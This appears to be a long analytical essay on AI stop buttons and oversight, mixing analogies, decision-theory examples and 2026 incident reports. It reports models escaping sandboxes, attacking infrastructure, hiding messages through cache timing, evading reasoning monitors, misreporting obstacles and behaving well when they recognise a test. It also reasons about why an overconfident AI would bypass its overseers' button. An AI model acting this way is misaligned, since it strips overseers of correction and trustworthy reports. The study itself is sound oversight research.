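Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about a dozen people walked past him. Perez, citing surveillance video and local reporting, writes that riders went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button next to them. Someone first called for help after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

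The danger was flagrant, and for most of those twenty minutes there was time to act. Nobody needed permission, either. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes a transit authority statement reminding the public that anyone can stop an escalator with the red button at its top or bottom. The case suggests that the right to press a stop button is not enough.

Indifference explains only part of the riders' inaction. Two people pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so they had seen that he was in trouble and wanted to help, but they did not use the button. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage by Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so people in general are not as passive as the riders at Davis. At least the two who tried to help seem not to have considered that the machine had a button and that they could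 press it themselves.

In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead pressed the emergency stop, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The transit authority had run a campaign between the two accidents to remind riders of the buttons. One success is slim evidence that the campaign worked, especially since the July helper was also on the escalator, while the people who passed McCluskey were on the staircase alongside. But it does show that ordinary passengers can press the button in time to limit an injury, even if all they know about escalators is what the button is for.

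*Escalator Safety* (2026), from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, similarly tells riders to plan ahead and note where the emergency buttons are as they approach. This advice makes sense if people seldom think of a button during an emergency unless they noticed it beforehand.

Making a button more prominent raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the earlier formulas. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. On British trains, where passengers know about the alarms, one operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

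Expertise doesn't guarantee that an overseer will press the stop button either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt if their approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is coming in too fast. They know the rule and can see their instruments, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Some of the pilots who continued may have judged, correctly, that they could land safely. Still, the rate is so low that it is hard to blame missed stops on ignorance alone, and even informed overseers can fail to stop much of the danger they are able to see.

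Everyone on the escalator at Davis had the right to stop it, so it was nobody's job in particular. A company overseeing an AI can give the job to a named person, who cannot assume that somebody else will do it. But that person would face a long wait, and Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires intervention, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

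An overseer also has more to lose by pressing the button than a passer-by, who loses nothing by stopping an escalator for a few minutes. Halting an AI system that earns money, or that thousands of people rely on, exposes the overseer to blame if the alarm turns out to be false, and the evidence is unlikely to be as plain as a man caught by his shirt. A firm that profits from the system may not want its overseer to press the button readily. All this makes a low hit rate more likely among AI overseers who have only flagrant signs to go on, even if they notice those signs.

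### What hit rate can the record support?

The incidents in Perez's study that come closest to testing overseers are the 581 in which somebody could have stopped the system. People stopped it in 241 of these, or about 41%, and left the opportunity unused in the other 340. That 41% isn't necessarily the hit rate of a real overseer with a real button.

The figure can't support that conclusion, because the database leaves out some dangers that overseers stopped early, as well as harms that nobody noticed. A stop that quietly prevents all harm is unlikely to make the news. The database does accept near harms, which could include some of these stops, but it doesn't label them consistently, so nobody knows how many it holds. If overseers had caught another 581 cases early and never reported them, matching the 581 known cases, the true share would be about 71%. If those extra cases were instead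 harms that nobody ever noticed, it would be about 21%, and the record doesn't show which estimate is closer.

The 41% is also not weighted by severity. Most of the database concerns misinformation, deepfakes, defamation and biased classification. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involve systems that act over many steps with limited supervision, which are the main subject of the dispute over stop buttons. Of those, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of incidents involving non-agentic tools. This mildly supports the reply, but the coders were less reliable in judging how autonomous a system was, and Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or those systems are more dangerous.

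The count of stops also combines decisions by agencies, which may have engineers and lawyers to consult before suspending a permit, with decisions by nervous managers, so it doesn't isolate overseers who recognize only flagrant danger. The count of 340 unused opportunities doesn't distinguish people who saw the danger and did nothing from people who never saw it.

The catalogue lists only harms, so it leaves out false alarms, where somebody stopped a harmless system for no good reason. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can check whether a button would beat the fallback. If we take the 41% at face value, as if it were weighted by severity, and assume the overseer also stopped 2% of harmless actions, the button would be worth having for any system whose potential harm was between about 5% and 166% of its potential good. If the overseer stopped 20% of harmless actions, the range would shrink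 to between about 49% and 136%.

These incidents show that people sometimes notice and stop familiar kinds of danger. In July, a passenger and a security team each stopped something they could not have explained, and both limited the damage. A defense of the stop button requires relatively little if overseers need to catch only one catastrophe in twenty, as in the first batch of tasks, but these cases don't support a defense that needs them to catch seven in ten. Neither rate has been tested for the systems the objection describes, because none of these incidents involves a catastrophe planned by a system far more capable than the people watching it.

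## What does a stop buy when nobody understands what went wrong?

People who press a stop button because something looks wrong often don't know what is wrong. In the thousand-task example, such a press was worth only the harm it prevented, and the halted task was worth zero. In practice, people can often restart a halted task, and by then somebody may have found out whether it was safe. A press can therefore be worth more than it was in that example, depending on what people do while the task is stopped.

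### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s while studying decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Development can be postponed but not reversed. If better information will arrive later, a planner should therefore require more than a positive average return before building, because building gives up the chance to act on that information. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages, a common shortcut, choose irreversible projects too often.

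The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proved a more general result in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who always picks the option with the highest expected utility:

E[ max E(U | what she learns) ] ≥ max E(U)

She picks the best option now on the right side, while on the left she learns something first and then picks the best option given what she learned. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay can read the forecast and still do whatever she would have done without it, so on average she can't lose by reading it. She gains if some possible forecast would change her mind. The proof assumes that reading the forecast takes no time, effort or money, that it doesn't alter the weather, and that she knows how far to trust the forecast.

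People can usually undo a pause in running an AI system but not a catastrophe, so stopping can be the right decision even if the alarm proves false. Similarly, someone who smells gas is right to leave the house, even if the smell turns out to come from the drains.

### What a pause is worth

Suppose that running a system now would gain 100 or lose 300, with equal chance. That averages −100, so the fallback is never to run it, which is worth 0. People can also pause for an investigation that costs 10 and reveals the truth with probability r. If they learn that the system is safe, they run it. Otherwise they leave it off. They collect the 100 only if the system is safe and they find that out, so the pause is worth

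r × ½ × 100 − 10 = 50r − 10

A pause is worthwhile only if r, the chance of learning the truth, exceeds one in five. At r = 0.6, the pause gains 20. A perfect overseer would know the truth without pausing and would gain 50, so the residual value is 20/50, or 40%. At r = 0, the pause loses 10, and a longer one would lose more.

These overseers pause in every case, so they don't need to tell one case from another. The last step of the objection therefore fails again, this time because a press that carries no information can still be worth something if somebody learns something afterwards. The pause has no value here if nobody does. Villagers who close a suspect well for a month and never test the water will know no more at the end than they did at the start. Overseers who understand little may be unable to learn much themselves, so they need engineers, outside evaluators or other AI systems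 to do it for them.

The findings must also be reliable. Suppose the investigators always reach a verdict, and are right with probability a whether the system is safe or not. Because the possible loss is three times the possible gain, a verdict of "safe" justifies running the system only if a is above 75%. In that range the pause is worth 200a − 160, so it is worthwhile only if a is above 80%. If the investigators are right 70% of the time, people should leave the system off whatever the verdict, and the pause loses them 10. If the investigation always returns "safe" and the overseer believes it, the result falls from 0 to −110. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because she is wrong about how far to trust what she learns.

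### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both from everyone, and the order became a crude stop button.

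According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a two-week review of the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code.

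If so, the alarm was largely false. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In the terms used earlier, the pause led to a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate. The models then came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the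 settlement as a fragile truce.

It is less clear how much of this learning required a stop. Anthropic could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models while customers kept using it, and on the day of the order it was already saying that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore had its main finding from the start, but the government could not simply accept a claim from an interested party. Much of the pause's value was in giving the government time to examine that claim. If the claim had been false, the stop would also have kept a dangerous model out of use in the meantime. When an investigation can proceed while the system runs, that protection is the only benefit of a halt, and on Anthropic's account there was little danger to avoid here.

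The episode may help less expert overseers next time. Anthropic says developers have no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale that would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A minister who can't write an exploit could still use these scores if she trusted whoever produced them.

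### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's pauses followed real escapes rather than false alarms. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

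OpenAI learned, or at least acknowledged, that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some training and test runs in which models used tools. Before restarting the large run, it tightened the isolation of risky jobs, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and required monitoring for all such runs by its stronger models. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity, so part of the burden of stopping continues after the pause ends.

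OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a test based on the incident. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra, a newer model, never did. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments.

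Engineers used this pause to investigate a failure and make specific repairs, so it seems to have been productive. But on 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, another OpenAI model got out of its closed training environment. It exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the internet's address directory, to reach an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

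The better monitoring seems to have helped people notice the second escape much sooner than the first, but the August repairs had not closed every route out. The example above assumes that people learn either everything or nothing, whereas a real investigation can find some faults and miss others. People may then mistake the repair of the known faults for proof that the system is safe. Conitzer raises this worry about any plan that relies on shutting an AI down after a disconcerting sign. He expects that even if developers deal with the particular problem before each restart, they will eventually meet a dangerous capability they did not anticipate.

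### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. This time, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it had teams of AI agents, powered by its models most skilled at hacking, look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines (the simulated computers that confine a program), and a way to send each other messages by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors.

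OpenAI had kept a few services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's admission that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws it had found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

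Few human overseers would have thought to look for messages in the timing of a processor's cache. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the tools built around its hacking models had "secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted". So overseers can leave much of the work of learning what went wrong to AI systems and get findings they could not have produced themselves. They can check a reported flaw by trying it, which takes far less skill than finding it. Checking that the agents reported everything they found is harder, and people deciding whether to restart would most like to rely on a report that lists no flaws.

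Outsiders knew even less. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

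In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had been preparing to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was shelved because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

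Evidence that the delay fixed these problems is mixed. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version released before the shelved 6.1. The two performed similarly on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but 6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back 6.1. The comparison doesn't include 6.1, so 6.2 might still be a large improvement on it.

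The same documentation reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Investigators in a future pause could then spend as long and run as many tests, but be less likely to learn the truth.

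By late November the pauses had become more frequent, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents pausing training and holding back models as part of how the company now paces development. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. Pre-training is the initial phase, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Staff at both companies said that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public.

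### If rivals carry on

A developer that pauses may let a less careful competitor overtake it. The fallback in the example was worth 0 because nobody ran the system. If a rival will run an equally dangerous system anyway, and a catastrophe would hurt everybody, then pausing loses 10 and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

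This objection is weaker when the danger comes from a company's own mistake. OpenAI's September escape came through a mistake in its own network, and leaving that mistake in place would be no safer if competitors kept training. Some findings also help rivals. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and disclosing it led to updated versions for everybody. The objection is stronger when several companies are about to reach the same dangerous capability, since one company's repairs may not protect the others.

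A joint pause would avoid the problem. Perez notes that 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called in July for an international capacity to slow the automation of AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints as capabilities grow, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Their endorsements aren't binding, so an overseer at one company can't yet count on the others stopping too. But the pauses of 2026 were short. A halt of eleven days, or even two weeks, seems very unlikely to give a rival a decisive lead, though a halt lasting years might.

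### If the pause ends too soon

A short pause invites suspicion that it ended for commercial reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that commercial pressure drove the decision. Still, the company that profits from restarting also decides whether it has learned enough to restart. Conitzer mentions the temptation to keep an AI running for its benefits when it should be off, and fears a race over who is comfortable taking the biggest risks. He argues that restarting makes sense only if people have studied what happened and learned something new. If they just switch the system back on with a weaker trigger, the original safeguard was pointless.

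The example shows how much this matters. So far the overseers have left the system off unless they learned that it was safe. Suppose instead that they restart unless they learn that it is dangerous. When the investigation finds nothing either way, they now run a system worth −100 on average, and the pause is worth

50r − 100(1 − r) − 10 = 150r − 110

The chance of learning the truth, r, must now exceed 73%, up from 20%, for a pause to beat never running the system. At r = 60%, the same investigation gains 20 under the earlier rule and loses 20 under this one. But even the hasty pause is better than running the system unchecked whenever r is above about 7%, so a company determined to restart can still gain from pausing first.

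Overseers who understand little can follow the stricter rule as easily as the looser one, because anyone can conclude "we still don't know". Their difficulty is keeping to it when people who know more want to restart. They have little legal support. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and that none fully specifies when operation may resume. He counts the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which depended on evidence, as an example of the structured reopening that most rules on stopping neglect.

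### If the lost benefits don't come back

Some of the harm from a pause is itself irreversible. The groups using Mythos 5 included people who defend important computer systems, and finding a flaw in July instead of June helps them less if an attacker has found it first. Someone who dies while a medical system is off doesn't benefit when it is turned back on. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies here, because stopping can close off options too.

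The greater the loss from pausing, the higher the chance of learning must be to justify it. If the loss is 30 instead of 10, that chance must exceed 60%. If the loss is 50 or more, pausing isn't worthwhile even when people are certain to learn, and they should use what they already know to choose between running the system and abandoning it.

The same calculation determines how long to wait. Suppose each week of pausing loses 10 units of value, and investigators have a 50% chance of finding the answer in the first week but only a 10% chance in each later week. On average, the first week brings a net gain of 15, and each later week a net loss of 5. If the first week turns up nothing, it isn't worth investigating further. The system is still as likely to be harmful as it was when they stopped it, so they should leave it off.

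## Does stopping safely take understanding of its own?

So far, people have lost time, money or a service they were using when someone pressed the stop button. But stopping some machines does more damage than leaving them running, because they keep something dangerous under control. If AI systems take on that kind of work, an overseer who rightly notices danger could make it worse by pressing the button.

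Perez distinguishes four types of stop by where they occur: on an escalator, in a chemical plant, on a railway and in an AI agent.

### Escalators and chemical plants

The escalator's stop button is closest to what defenders of an AI stop button have in mind. Anyone can see the danger and is allowed to press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. But an emergency stop is immediate and can injure people. For ordinary stops, engineers have a gentler "glide stop", which brought the steps on Washington's escalators to rest within 60 inches.

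Cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can cause the very release that the operators feared, because the plant may hold material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Plants therefore shut down in a set order, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown, even those who can recognise only flagrant danger, but left the power to order one with the qualified operator in charge.

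An industrial plant can stop safely even when nobody knows what is wrong with it. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, but it accidentally tripped them into their fail-safe mode. This shut the plant down and led to the malware's discovery. Engineers had designed the safe response beforehand, so it worked without anyone knowing the cause.

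### Railways

Railway signals admit one train at a time to each stretch of line, so a train that stops unexpectedly becomes a hazard to the next one. In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. A driver who set one off had to stop, and then assume danger if there was no further signal.

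On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop right away or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. So passengers can raise the alarm without knowing whether a tunnel is a good place to stop.

This arrangement has its own weakness, which is that people may act rashly if they see no response to an alarm. In August 2013, at Holland Park station on the London Underground, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. They could not open the doors, and investigators found that fear spread because they "perceived little or no response". About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Ten years later, about 100 people left a train in much the same way at Clapham Common.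 An AI overseer whose button only alerts the engineers might likewise cut power to the whole building, for example, if nobody answers.

Seven weeks before Holland Park, stopping a locomotive's engine contributed to the deaths of 47 people in Quebec. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air slowly leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded.

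The firefighters saw an obvious warning sign, acted promptly and followed instructions. But they could not have learned from the fire that the engine was helping to hold the train, so to stop the engine safely they needed to know about the brakes.

The thousand-task example left out this kind of harm. The flagrant-only overseer in it pressed the button 20 times and gained 181 units, so the button would still be worth having if each halt did up to about 9 units of harm, nine times the value of a good task. But if just one of the 20 halts caused a catastrophe worth −200, the gain of 181 would become a loss of 19.

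### What "off" can mean for an AI system

An AI agent is usually spread across several machines, and often across several companies. Perez separates the model, which produces text, from the program that acts on that text. A model told to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is conventional software, so people can halt it by conventional means, whatever the model produces. They can do this in several ways, each of which leaves something running.

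| Meaning of "off" | What can carry on | What the overseer has to know | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | The same program, restarted elsewhere | Which program it is and where it runs | Users of that agent |
| Revoke its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Work through other tools or accounts | Which credentials it holds | Anyone who shares those credentials |
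| Cut network access | Work on the disconnected machines, and instructions already sent | Which machines it uses | Everyone who reaches those machines remotely |
| Withdraw the model | The agent's program, which may switch to another model | Which model it uses | Every customer of that model |
| Power down the site | Copies at other sites | Which site it runs on | Everyone whose work runs there |

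An overseer who understands little can use the last two most easily, since they don't require finding the one agent that is misbehaving. They also disrupt everyone else the most. Suppose a finance manager sees money going to a supplier she has never heard of, and doesn't know which of the firm's thirty agents is sending it. She can ask the bank to freeze the account, which stops the suspicious payments but also stops Friday's wages from going out.

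Broad stops of this kind have already happened, as with the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Similarly, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010. A court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then replaced it with another that had the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs.

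Firms can stop AI agents more selectively if they prepare. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and give each its own identity, so that staff can cut off one agent's access without affecting the others. Many firms seem unprepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

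ITPro also quotes Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, who warns that losing access to a model could disrupt the work that depends on it overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives. Both men's companies sell security products, which gives them some interest in raising the concern, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a widely used model can disappear within days of its release.

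None of these stops undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments, and other systems may keep carrying out its earlier instructions. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, doctors may find half the records in the old database and half in the new one. Stopping an agent cleanly is like shutting down a chemical plant, because someone has to deal with each unfinished task in turn. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that people would need to work out what was left unfinished.

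No single party controls every way to stop an AI agent, either. The company using the agent can block its tools, the developer can withdraw the model, and a cloud provider may run the servers. Divided control made an earlier software threat, the Conficker worm, awkward to contain. From 2008, containing it took a voluntary coalition of antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

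Letting anyone press the button, as on an escalator, would let strangers misuse it. In one documented case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and gave it instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The Indian Express (2026) reports a similar fear that hackers could take over a built-in kill switch. A remote stop therefore needs some check on who is pressing it, but that check may delay or exclude someone with good reason to press.

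### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure once its rules on them apply. Article 14(4)(e) says this must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state. For an AI agent, whether a halt left it in a safe state would depend on which part its overseers stopped and what they preserved.

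The developer has to build the button, and the organisation using the system has to assign someone to oversee the system. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act also requires that organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions. But the developer writes those instructions, and the Act doesn't say what evidence justifies pressing the button or allow any public authority to press it.

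South Korean law comes closer to naming both a decision-maker and a trigger. The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. An official who knows nothing about AI could recognise that danger in at least some cases. However, the law doesn't specify which agency should act, and whoever receives the request may refuse with good cause. In Vietnam, after a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may order a suspension.

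In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to remain able to stop these systems and report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

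The bill specifies who decides, and they can act only after an incident is reported. That may be too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

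The bill goes further than most on stopping safely. It would have companies preserve the model and its records after a stop, and have the department consider requiring a way to move essential work to a backup system. But Perez points out that it doesn't set the order of its measures, the maximum length of a shutdown or the conditions for a restart.

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended, when unpassed bills lapse. Two other bills are called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House eight days later. ITPro and IT Brew outline these bills but don't identify who would decide when to press the button or what evidence they would need.

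No federal stop-button bill had become law by the start of December. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain while a Republican holds the presidency. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), expect that states may move faster.

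In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, state the conditions for a shutdown in advance, and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. His executive order of 18 September 2026 is more modest. According to The Indian Express, it sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and directs the panel to consider a kill switch as one option and study how it might work. That leaves open who would press the switch and on what evidence.

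### When a blunt stop is the safe default

Let p be the chance that a system is doing serious harm, L the harm that a stop would prevent, G the good that people would lose if the system is in fact harmless, and C the harm that the halt itself does. Stopping is better than carrying on if

pL > (1 − p)G + C

Suppose L is 1,000 and G is 20. If halting does no harm of its own, a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify it. If halting does 500 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 51%. An overseer with only a vague sense that something is wrong can often justify halting in the first case but seldom in the second, so overseers have to be better at recognising danger when halting does more harm.

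Estimating C also takes understanding, but of a more ordinary kind. People need to know who relies on the system, what it is preventing, and what happens to work it leaves half done. They can learn this without following its reasoning, and engineers can do most of it before anyone switches the system on. If someone had told the firefighters above Lac-Mégantic that the engine supplied air to the brakes, they could have asked for more hand brakes to be set before they left.

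C is usually small for a training run or an internal test, because no customers depend on the system yet and developers can save their progress and resume later. A blunt stop is then the safe default, even for overseers who understand very little. It is also the safe default for a chatbot that people use for convenience, though it will annoy them. It is not the safe default for a system that controls a reactor or keeps a water supply running, unless operators can take over at once or a simpler system can do the job. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. This would lower C, so overseers would need less discernment to stop a system safely.

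Regulators have made blunt stops work in a field where halting at the wrong moment would be fatal. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, before anyone had established the cause. It let planes already in the air continue to their next scheduled landing. Officials didn't need to understand the flight-control software to know that a plane has to land before anyone can safely switch it off.

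## How would a capable system treat a button held by people it thinks incompetent?

A capable AI system might estimate how good its overseers' judgement is and treat their stop button accordingly, whereas a grounded aircraft stays on the ground however little the official who grounded it knows about flight software. The earlier calculations counted an incompetent overseer's missed catastrophes and false alarms, but assumed that the system stopped whenever somebody pressed the button. If incompetence also gives the system a reason to get round the button, those calculations overstate the button's value.

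### Why a helpful system might stop deferring

The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human because her decision is evidence about what is best for her. If the robot could learn nothing from her decisions, it would have no reason to wait.

If a toddler riding alone in a driverless car pressed its stop button, the press would give the car almost no information. A car built to serve the child's interests would therefore do best to disable the button, and few parents would object. But a system far more capable than people might rate its adult overseers' judgment about as low as the car rates the toddler's.

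*The Off-Switch Game* proves that a robot certain of what the human wants will defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is sure that an action is worth +10 to her, and that she would allow it 99% of the time. Waiting for her decision yields 9.9 on average and acting at once yields 10, so it acts. If it is sure the action is worth −10, it switches itself off, because there is a small chance she would mistakenly allow the action.

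A less certain system can tolerate some mistakes by its overseer. It compares the harm it expects her to prevent with the good work it expects her to interrupt. People would make the same comparison when deciding whether a button is worth having, but the system uses its own estimates. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, the flagrant-only overseer's button was worth 181 units, and the system's potential harm was 67% of its potential good. If an overconfident system put that figure at 5%, it would expect the overseer to prevent about 15 units of harm and waste 19 units of good work. It would then bypass the button in the belief that this would benefit people, and they would lose the 181 units. Overconfident systems, which may need correction most, are therefore especially likely to escape it.

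Developers could make the system less sure of itself, but this may also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot serving customers whose wishes it could only partly observe. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

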